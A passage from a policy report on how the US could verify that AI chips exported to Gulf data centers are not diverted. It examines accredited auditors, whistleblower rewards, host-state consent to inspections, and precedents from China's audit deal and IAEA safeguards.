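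That would require more specialists. The firm calls talent the "binding constraint" because few people understand export law, AI security, cloud engineering and dealings with regulators. It estimates that a large project starting from nothing needs 12 to 36 months to reach its first verified operation. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked for a Gulf operator would exclude many of the people who know how these sites work. The fewer qualified people there are, the more independence BIS has to give up to get competent ones.

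### Auditors under pressure

In September 2020, five auditing organisations, including Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD, told the Wall Street Journal that they would stop inspecting factories for labour abuses in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Police control there was so heavy that workers could not speak freely to inspectors. A state can therefore make honest auditing impossible without interfering with the auditors themselves, and a firm's best response may be to refuse to certify anything.

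Server audits depend less on witnesses than labour audits do, because intimidating staff does not change the signature a chip produces. But an auditor still has to ask technicians who holds the administrator passwords and whether anyone has told them to ignore a customer. A technician whose residence permit depends on the employer may be as guarded as a factory worker. A good report could also help the Gulf states obtain more chips, an incentive that Xinjiang's authorities did not have with labour inspectors.

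In early 2025, the press reported that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Humain's majority owner, had suspended PwC from new advisory work for about a year. PwC's auditing work for the fund reportedly continued. Reports linked the suspension to a dispute over PwC's attempt to recruit a senior executive from one of the fund's projects, so the case is not evidence that the fund punishes auditors for unwelcome findings. It does show that the fund can hurt a firm financially without dismissing it as auditor, by withholding other and often more profitable work. A firm that inspected Humain while selling advice to the fund's other companies would have to consider that risk.

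Matthew Hedges's case is the most alarming, though the least like an audit. In May 2018 the UAE detained Hedges, a British doctoral student who had been researching its security policy, and held him largely in solitary confinement. That November a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, and the president pardoned him days later. Hedges and the British government denied that he was a spy. Britain is a close partner of the UAE, yet getting him home took more than six months.

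Hedges was a student with no official mandate, and the UAE had never agreed to his enquiries. An inspector working under an agreement between governments would be much safer. But an auditor of a data center might ask similar questions, such as which security agencies have access to a building, and would know what had happened to Hedges. One arrest is weak evidence of how often the UAE would do this, but it may be enough to make a resident auditor with a family there avoid asking a question.

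In a dispute over an audit of a Dubai gold refiner, the pressure that mattered most came through the auditor's own employer. Amjad Rihan, a partner at the accounting firm EY, led the audit and raised concerns that he thought the firm and the local gold regulator handled improperly. He left Dubai and went public. In 2020 an English court awarded him about $10.8 million from EY, which disputed the ruling.

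### Accreditation by BIS

The most developed remedy is a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for private firms to inspect exported goods under BIS's supervision. As Grunewald summarises it in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, importers of certain goods would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out. The auditor would mainly make random visits to data centers, and would report evidence of a violation to BIS.

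Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors visited large sites more often than small ones. This would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' price. At that rate, auditing G42's first 35,000 chips would cost $87,500 a year. BIS would need the equivalent of three full-time staff for two to five months to start the programme and 6 to 14 full-time staff to run it, though he is highly uncertain about these staffing estimates.

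The estimate comes to about $3,000 per inspection. That might pay for a quick count by a local inspector, but probably not for a specialist to fly in, disconnect 29 servers and test each one. The estimate also covers only checks for diversion, so auditing customers would cost extra. Even at ten times the price, the programme would cost a tiny fraction of what the chips cost.

| Question | BIS officer | Consultant at KAUST | Accredited auditor, as proposed |
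|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | US government | Not stated, presumably KAUST | Importer |
| Who appoints? | BIS | Not stated, but the Commerce Department approves | Importer, from BIS's list |
| Who grants entry to the country? | Host state | Host state | Host state |
| Who can punish? | US government, and the host by expulsion | Commerce Department, client and host state | BIS, client and host state |
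| Who sees the report first? | BIS | Not stated | Not settled, but evidence of violations goes to BIS |
| Could it be checking its own work? | Unlikely | Possibly | Possibly, unless BIS forbids it |

The main objection is that the importer chooses the auditor. An operator with something to hide would look for the most accommodating firm on the list, and the other firms would notice who won the contracts. BIS's power to penalise auditors helps only when they skip steps. An auditor who follows the plan exactly but accepts a weak explanation for a missing server may not have broken any rule.

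Several of the candidates share the weaknesses seen in the cases. Grunewald suggests the Big Four accounting firms, which include PwC and EY, and inspection companies such as Bureau Veritas and TÜV. The Big Four earn so much from advising Gulf governments that an $87,500 audit fee is trivial by comparison.

BIS would also have to supervise the auditors, and the Inspector General has already criticized how BIS tracks its own checks. But Salehi, a former inspector general of another federal agency, expects such criticism to lead to tighter enforcement (*When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*, 2026). A firm that must file a report on a fixed date might also be easier to supervise than a dozen officers on different continents.

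Under Grunewald's plan, BIS could make audits a licence condition or offer an exemption to buyers that accept them. The licence condition would suit Humain, but BIS would have to make audits a term of renewing G42's approval.

### Payment, rotation and protection

A common fund would keep importers from paying their auditors directly. Each importer would pay a fee into the fund, and BIS would assign auditors at random and pay them a fixed amount. On Grunewald's figures, the fee would be $2.50 per chip per year. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested a similar system on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, with random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements at some plants. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully than those chosen and paid by the factories, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

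This is strong evidence on payment and appointment, but the Gujarat regulator was on its own territory and wanted accurate readings. In the Gulf, the host state might itself have something to hide. A pool also reduces the competition that Grunewald expects to lower costs, and BIS might need new authority from Congress to collect the money.

Rotating auditors every few years limits how close an auditor and client can become. It also gives auditors a reason to be careful, since a successor will soon test the same servers. However, each new team has to learn the site, and with so few specialists, the same two or three firms might take turns and have little reason to expose one another's mistakes. Rotation is more useful if the new auditor must retest part of the old one's sample and report any differences to BIS.

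Neither measure protects anyone from arrest. A host state may not detain an accredited diplomat, though it can expel one without giving a reason. Consular officers have narrower protection, and private contractors normally have none. The United States could attach specialists to its embassies in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh as staff, if the host governments accepted them, but that would turn a private audit back into a government inspection and use up the public posts that accrediting private auditors was meant to save. Locally hired interpreters and technicians could still be arrested. Diplomatic status also does not entitle anyone to enter a data center.

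Sending reports straight to the US government would stop an operator from softening them first. Operators would object, with some justification, that auditors make mistakes and that reports may contain customers' secrets. The auditor could send the same text to BIS and the operator at the same time and let the operator attach corrections. The host state might regard this as spying unless it had agreed to it in writing, which is a serious risk for a resident auditor after the Hedges case.

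BIS also has an interest in favorable audits. Its parent, the Commerce Department, approved the Gulf sales and has praised them publicly, so a report of missing chips would embarrass the department's leaders as well as the operator. An auditor who wants more appointments from the department may be reluctant to report missing chips. Copying reports to the department's Inspector General, or to the congressional committees that oversee BIS, would make unfavorable findings harder to suppress.

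### Rewards for whistleblowers

An insider may know things that no visiting auditor could find, such as which customer is a front. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay insiders who report what they know. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in April. The bill was pending in the House in June, according to a law firm's article, *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026), and the full House does not appear to have voted since. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

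The bill would require BIS to open a secure portal for tips, keep informants' names confidential and begin an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Informants, including those who are not US citizens, would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if their original information led to a fine of more than $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a summary of the House version.

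In one smuggling case that NTD describes, 750 servers cost roughly $170 million, or about $227,000 each, so 22 would be worth about $5 million. If BIS imposed its maximum fine of twice that value, about $10 million, an engineer who exposed the diversion of those 22 servers could receive a life-changing $1 million to $3 million.

The whistleblower reward depends on BIS collecting the fine, which can take years and is hard when the company has no assets in the United States. The ban on retaliation would let a dismissed employee sue, but that is much less useful against a state-owned employer in Riyadh than against an American cloud company. No American statute can stop the UAE from cancelling a technician's residence permit or prosecuting them for revealing secrets.

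Rewards are therefore most promising where an American company operates the data center or supplied the chips, because BIS can collect from it. They also suit informants who have already left the Gulf. Many of the engineers and technicians in Gulf data centers are foreigners who will eventually go home, and a former employee in another country can describe a hidden customer at much less risk than one still working there.

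## Host-state consent to foreign inspection

An informant can tell BIS which data hall in Abu Dhabi to inspect, but BIS officers can inspect it only if the Emirati government consents. Accredited private auditors also need its consent.

### Where American law stops

US agencies tell foreign companies that "the law follows the goods", as Avellar and Grunewald note, so a Dubai company can break the EAR by reselling an American server to its neighbour. BIS can fine that company from Washington without the host government's consent. Arresting its manager is harder, because he has to travel or another government has to hand him over, and the United States has long lacked an extradition treaty with the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

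Under international law, a state may often make rules about conduct abroad, but it may not enforce them or otherwise use its powers on another state's territory without that state's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in the Lotus case in 1927. A US warrant can require a US company to hand over records it stores abroad, but it does not authorize US agents to enter a data center in Abu Dhabi.

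Inspectors need the host state's consent even if the operator invites them. G42 could promise BIS access in a contract, and the UAE could then refuse the officer a visa or order G42 to keep the data hall closed. The UAE could also block inspections of American-operated data centers on its territory.

### Three kinds of consent

General consent is a promise to allow inspections, usually in an agreement between governments. Consent to a visit lets particular people enter a particular building on an agreed date. Consent to surprise visits lets inspectors arrive with little or no notice.

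General consent deters almost nobody by itself, since a host can accept the principle and never find a convenient date. Consent to a visit produces evidence, but the operator has time to prepare. Only surprise visits make it risky to move hardware between inspections. Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at random, four times a year on average, and check every server. If an operator lends a server to a buyer in China,

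chance of a visit while it is away = 1 − e^(−visits per year × years away)

The chance is about 63% if the server is away for 90 days and 98% if it is away for a year. With a week's notice, the operator could fly the server back, and the chance would fall to about zero however often the inspectors came.

Surprise visits are much less effective against forbidden customers, because an operator can close an account while the inspectors are still at the gate. A host state that is cheating can also keep the inspectors out. The refusal is then the only evidence, so the two governments need to agree beforehand on the consequences of a refusal.

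### China and the 60-day deadlines

China has long given BIS general consent to inspections. Under a 2004 understanding, its Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends officials along. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, said the ministry routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed half a day for a check, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). At five minutes per server, an inspector could read about 48 serial numbers in four hours. In a large data center, that sample would have a 95% chance of revealing a missing server only if at least 6% of the servers were missing.

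In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began treating a government's sustained lack of cooperation with its checks as a reason to put the company concerned on the Entity List, even if the company could do nothing about it. Its *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) describes how governments had blocked checks by leaving requests unanswered, preventing scheduling or refusing to set timely dates.

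A policy memo set deadlines that stop a host government from protecting a company by staying silent. If a check has not happened within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the host government still prevents the check for another 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the much harsher Entity List, JD Supra reports.

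BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List at the same time, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory and ShanghaiTech University. China had a strong reason to let the checks go ahead. BIS later removed 27 entities from the list after verifying them, according to a law firm's summary, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. The trade press reported a surge in completed checks in China in 2023.

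According to LexBlog, BIS moved nine Russian entities from the Unverified List to the Entity List because the Russian government had not cooperated, and these were the first listings under the new rule. The threat of listing probably failed because, after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States had already cut Russia off from most of the goods at stake.

The policy is better at securing access for inspectors than at detecting violations, because an operator that faces no penalty for up to 60 days, and no Entity List process for about 120, has ample time to retrieve its servers or build replicas.

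### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

China resisted another American inspector for much longer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created in 2002, inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. In 2009, China restricted access to audit papers, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot programme in 2016, which ended in an impasse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022).

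In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If Chinese authorities obstructed inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for three consecutive years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to ban trading in the companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. About 200 Chinese companies, worth some $1.3 trillion, were trading on American exchanges. China signed an agreement on inspections in August 2022, about two years before the first bans could take effect.

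The two governments described it differently:

| Question | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to inspect? | The PCAOB alone | Regulators communicate thoroughly when planning inspections |
| Who handles the documents? | The PCAOB sees everything and keeps what it needs | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Who conducts interviews? | The PCAOB has direct access to audit staff | Chinese authorities take part |
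| Is it reciprocal? | No mention | Yes |

The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), published on the day of the deal, gives the American terms. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported the Chinese regulator's view that each side could inspect relevant firms in the other country. Both sides accepted "view only" procedures for some sensitive data. The SEC did not publish the text, reportedly at China's request.

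The PCAOB tested the agreement before lifting the threat. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reviewing eight audits by two firms. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies, and added one after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. They set two deadlines for handing over documents, and the Chinese authorities met both. In December 2022 the PCAOB declared that it had complete access and said it would reconsider at once if China obstructed access, according to its second *FACT SHEET*, from that month.

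China could also remove some sensitive companies from the arrangement. Two weeks before the deal, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on mainland and Hong Kong firms in May 2023 and imposed $7.9 million in fines in a set of Chinese cases that November, according to its *All International Updates* page. In October 2026 its chairman watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). American officials still doubt that the access is complete. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, Roland (2026) reports in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*.

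### Iraq's undeclared buildings

Before 1991, Iraq let the IAEA inspect only the nuclear material that Iraq chose to declare. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha complex near Baghdad and correctly found the declared stocks in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings at the same complex and at sites that Iraq had never declared.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to accept inspections at undeclared sites as well as declared ones. In September 1991 Iraqi guards held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give up documents about the weapons programme, but they eventually left with the documents. Over the next few years, inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme. But Iraq had agreed to inspections only under sanctions and the threat of force, and it stopped cooperating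 in 1998.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection effort to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Any host state can cite that episode as a reason to doubt inspectors who say they only want to check serial numbers.

An agreement that let BIS inspect only G42's declared campuses would repeat the mistake of nuclear safeguards before 1991, which in practice covered only declared sites. Inspectors would also need a way to ask about other buildings, for instance when power use or shipping records suggested they held chips.

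### The UAE's nuclear agreement

The IAEA responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. They can generally ask to enter a location on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. The host state must give inspectors multiple-entry visas, so it can't learn of each trip from a visa application. It can restrict what they see to protect commercial or security secrets, which is known as managed access, but it must then try to meet their needs in another way.

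The UAE voluntarily gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two ways to make material for a bomb, in a cooperation agreement with the United States that took effect in 2009. It wanted nuclear power and needed the agreement to use American technology, including in the reactors it later ordered from South Korea. It also voluntarily agreed to adopt the Additional Protocol, which entered into force for the UAE in 2010. The United States can demand the return of the nuclear equipment and material it supplied if the UAE ends IAEA safeguards. The UAE can ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms.

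The UAE now has four reactors at Barakah, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024. The agreement also helped the country's reputation, five years after the Khan network was exposed. The agreement is the best evidence that the Emirati government will accept short-notice inspection of something it values highly.

The analogy is weaker here because IAEA inspectors work for an international body, while BIS officers work for a foreign government with its own commercial interests. No international agency inspects AI chips. Saudi Arabia also differs from the UAE, because for years it resisted the nuclear terms that the UAE accepted.

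### Why states agreed

| Case | What the state wanted | Cost of refusing | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS checks in China | American goods | Listing of its companies after fixed deadlines | Chinese officials attend |
| Chinese audit firms | American investors | A trading ban on a date set by law | View-only papers, and some state companies left the exchange |
| Iraq after 1991 | An end to sanctions | Continued sanctions and military force | Little |
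| UAE nuclear power | Reactors and a better reputation | Loss of supply and a demand to return equipment | Managed access |

In each case the state wanted something that others could withhold. It mattered whether the benefit was ongoing, because a state that has already received everything it wanted has little reason to keep admitting inspectors. Chinese companies continually need American investors, and reactors need fresh fuel every year or two.

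The penalties worked better when they did not depend on a new political decision. The delisting law's countdown continued unless American officials found that China had opened up to inspection. Most export rules require officials to act against a valuable customer, which they often put off.

Formal reciprocity featured mainly in the audit deal, where it let China present the deal as a bargain between equals and required little of the United States. Protecting secrets was probably more important, since China's stated objection had been about national security from the start.

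### The Gulf states' case

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could reasonably object to inspections, most simply on grounds of sovereignty. The United States would not let Emirati officials walk unannounced into an American data center just because its owner had bought something from Abu Dhabi, so the Gulf states can ask why a purchase from the United States should give American officials that right.

A more practical objection is that the inspected halls may also run government work. An inspector who counts a defence ministry's chips learns how much computing power the ministry has, even without seeing any files. The American government would refuse a comparable request about its own intelligence agencies. An operator could put state work in a separate hall and let inspectors into the rest, much as China took some companies off American exchanges. But a closed hall would also be the obvious place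 to hide chips. One compromise would be to record each chip as it enters or leaves the state's hall, so inspectors could check the total without seeing the work.

The two states can also object to being treated worse than American allies. The UAE joined the most favoured group of export destinations in July 2026, and it would be odd to give it that status and then demand inspections that Germany or Japan would not accept. This objection is weaker against ordinary end-use checks, because BIS also stations officers in Frankfurt, Ottawa and Helsinki, than against resident inspectors and surprise visits. Washington could answer it by basing the stricter terms on a site's size rather than its country, so that a very large cluster anywhere would face the same visits.

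The UAE's nuclear agreement also suggests that the country will watch what terms Saudi Arabia gets. If the United States demanded surprise visits in Abu Dhabi but settled for scheduled ones in Riyadh, Emirati officials would have good reason to complain. A common standard would be easier to defend. Export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments whose participation matters, as Scher and Thiergart point out.

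In return, the United States could let Emirati and Saudi engineers observe the same checks at an American data center. It could also promise that inspectors would carry no recording equipment of their own and would keep customers' names confidential.

### Leverage before and after delivery

The United States has the most influence over a host state before it ships the chips. Suppose BIS divided an order of 35,000 chips into seven batches of 5,000 and released each batch only after inspectors had checked the previous one. No more than 5,000 chips would be unchecked at once, and a host that refused a visit would lose the next batch. After the last batch arrived, the United States would lose this leverage unless the host wanted to order more.

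BIS can still pause licensing for Humain, which needs licences. In July, BIS gave up the automatic pause for the approved entities in the UAE. If the UAE refused a visit now, BIS would have to withdraw an approval or impose a new licence requirement, and either step would embarrass the Commerce Department.

The 60-day policy also has a gap in the Gulf, because BIS cannot use its main Entity List rule against a "U.S. person", which includes companies organised under American law. If the UAE blocked an inspection of a Microsoft data center, BIS could not respond by listing Microsoft. It also could not list G42 itself if G42 became an American company to keep its approval, although it could probably still list subsidiaries incorporated in the UAE. Making G42 an American company, a change meant to bring it closer to American control, would therefore weaken one of BIS's ways of getting inspectors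 in.

Once the chips are installed, threatening to withhold spare parts gives the exporting state less leverage than it had when it could refuse licences. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 35,000 chips that received no replacements would lose about 630 in four years, less than 2%. Newer, hotter machines may fail more often, and servers have other parts that wear out, but a host could stock up on spares in advance.

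Withholding software updates would hurt more. The chips would keep running on their existing software, but new models and features would gradually stop working well on them. Nvidia offers much of its software for free download, so it is hard to deny to one customer. Cutting off security fixes would also make the site easier to break into, endangering the foreign customers and model developers that the United States wants to protect.

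Services that the host uses every day give quicker leverage. A developer that holds the keys to its weights can stop its model from running in Abu Dhabi within minutes, and an American cloud company can close accounts. But these private companies have contracts to honour, and their most valuable customers may have done nothing wrong, so the US government would probably have to order or persuade them to act.

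Threatening to withhold future chips remains the United States' strongest leverage for securing inspections, provided the Gulf states keep wanting each new generation and have no comparable supplier. The threat must also be credible. American officials approved billions of dollars in new arms sales to countries they were investigating for misusing earlier weapons, and a Gulf government could reasonably expect similar leniency over chips.

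G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, which makes this expiry the closest equivalent to the delisting law. But BIS linked the approval to the companies becoming US companies, not to their admitting inspectors.

### Published rights of access

BIS's published texts give American officials little authority they could cite to enter a data center. The July rule that BIS published in the Federal Register includes no right of entry.

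Licence exception STA has long required some foreign companies that receive military items to agree in writing to an American end-use check. The July rule opened that exception to some recipients in the UAE, but not to G42 or Core42. The requirement does not help with AI chips, because approved recipients can get them without the exception. It would also bind only the company that signed, not the Emirati state.

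Other inspection rights may exist in the unpublished security conditions for G42 and Humain, or in the assurance agreement between the US and Emirati governments, which also does not seem to be public. By contrast, the UAE's nuclear agreement and the Additional Protocol are public, including how much notice inspectors must give.

BIS could ask for similar terms before renewing G42's approval. The Emirati government, as well as G42, would agree to visits on 24 hours' notice, visas issued in advance, managed access to data halls used for government work, and a procedure for undeclared buildings. New deliveries would stop automatically if the Emirati government refused a visit. The US and Emirati governments could publish these terms without revealing anything that would help someone steal chips or weights.
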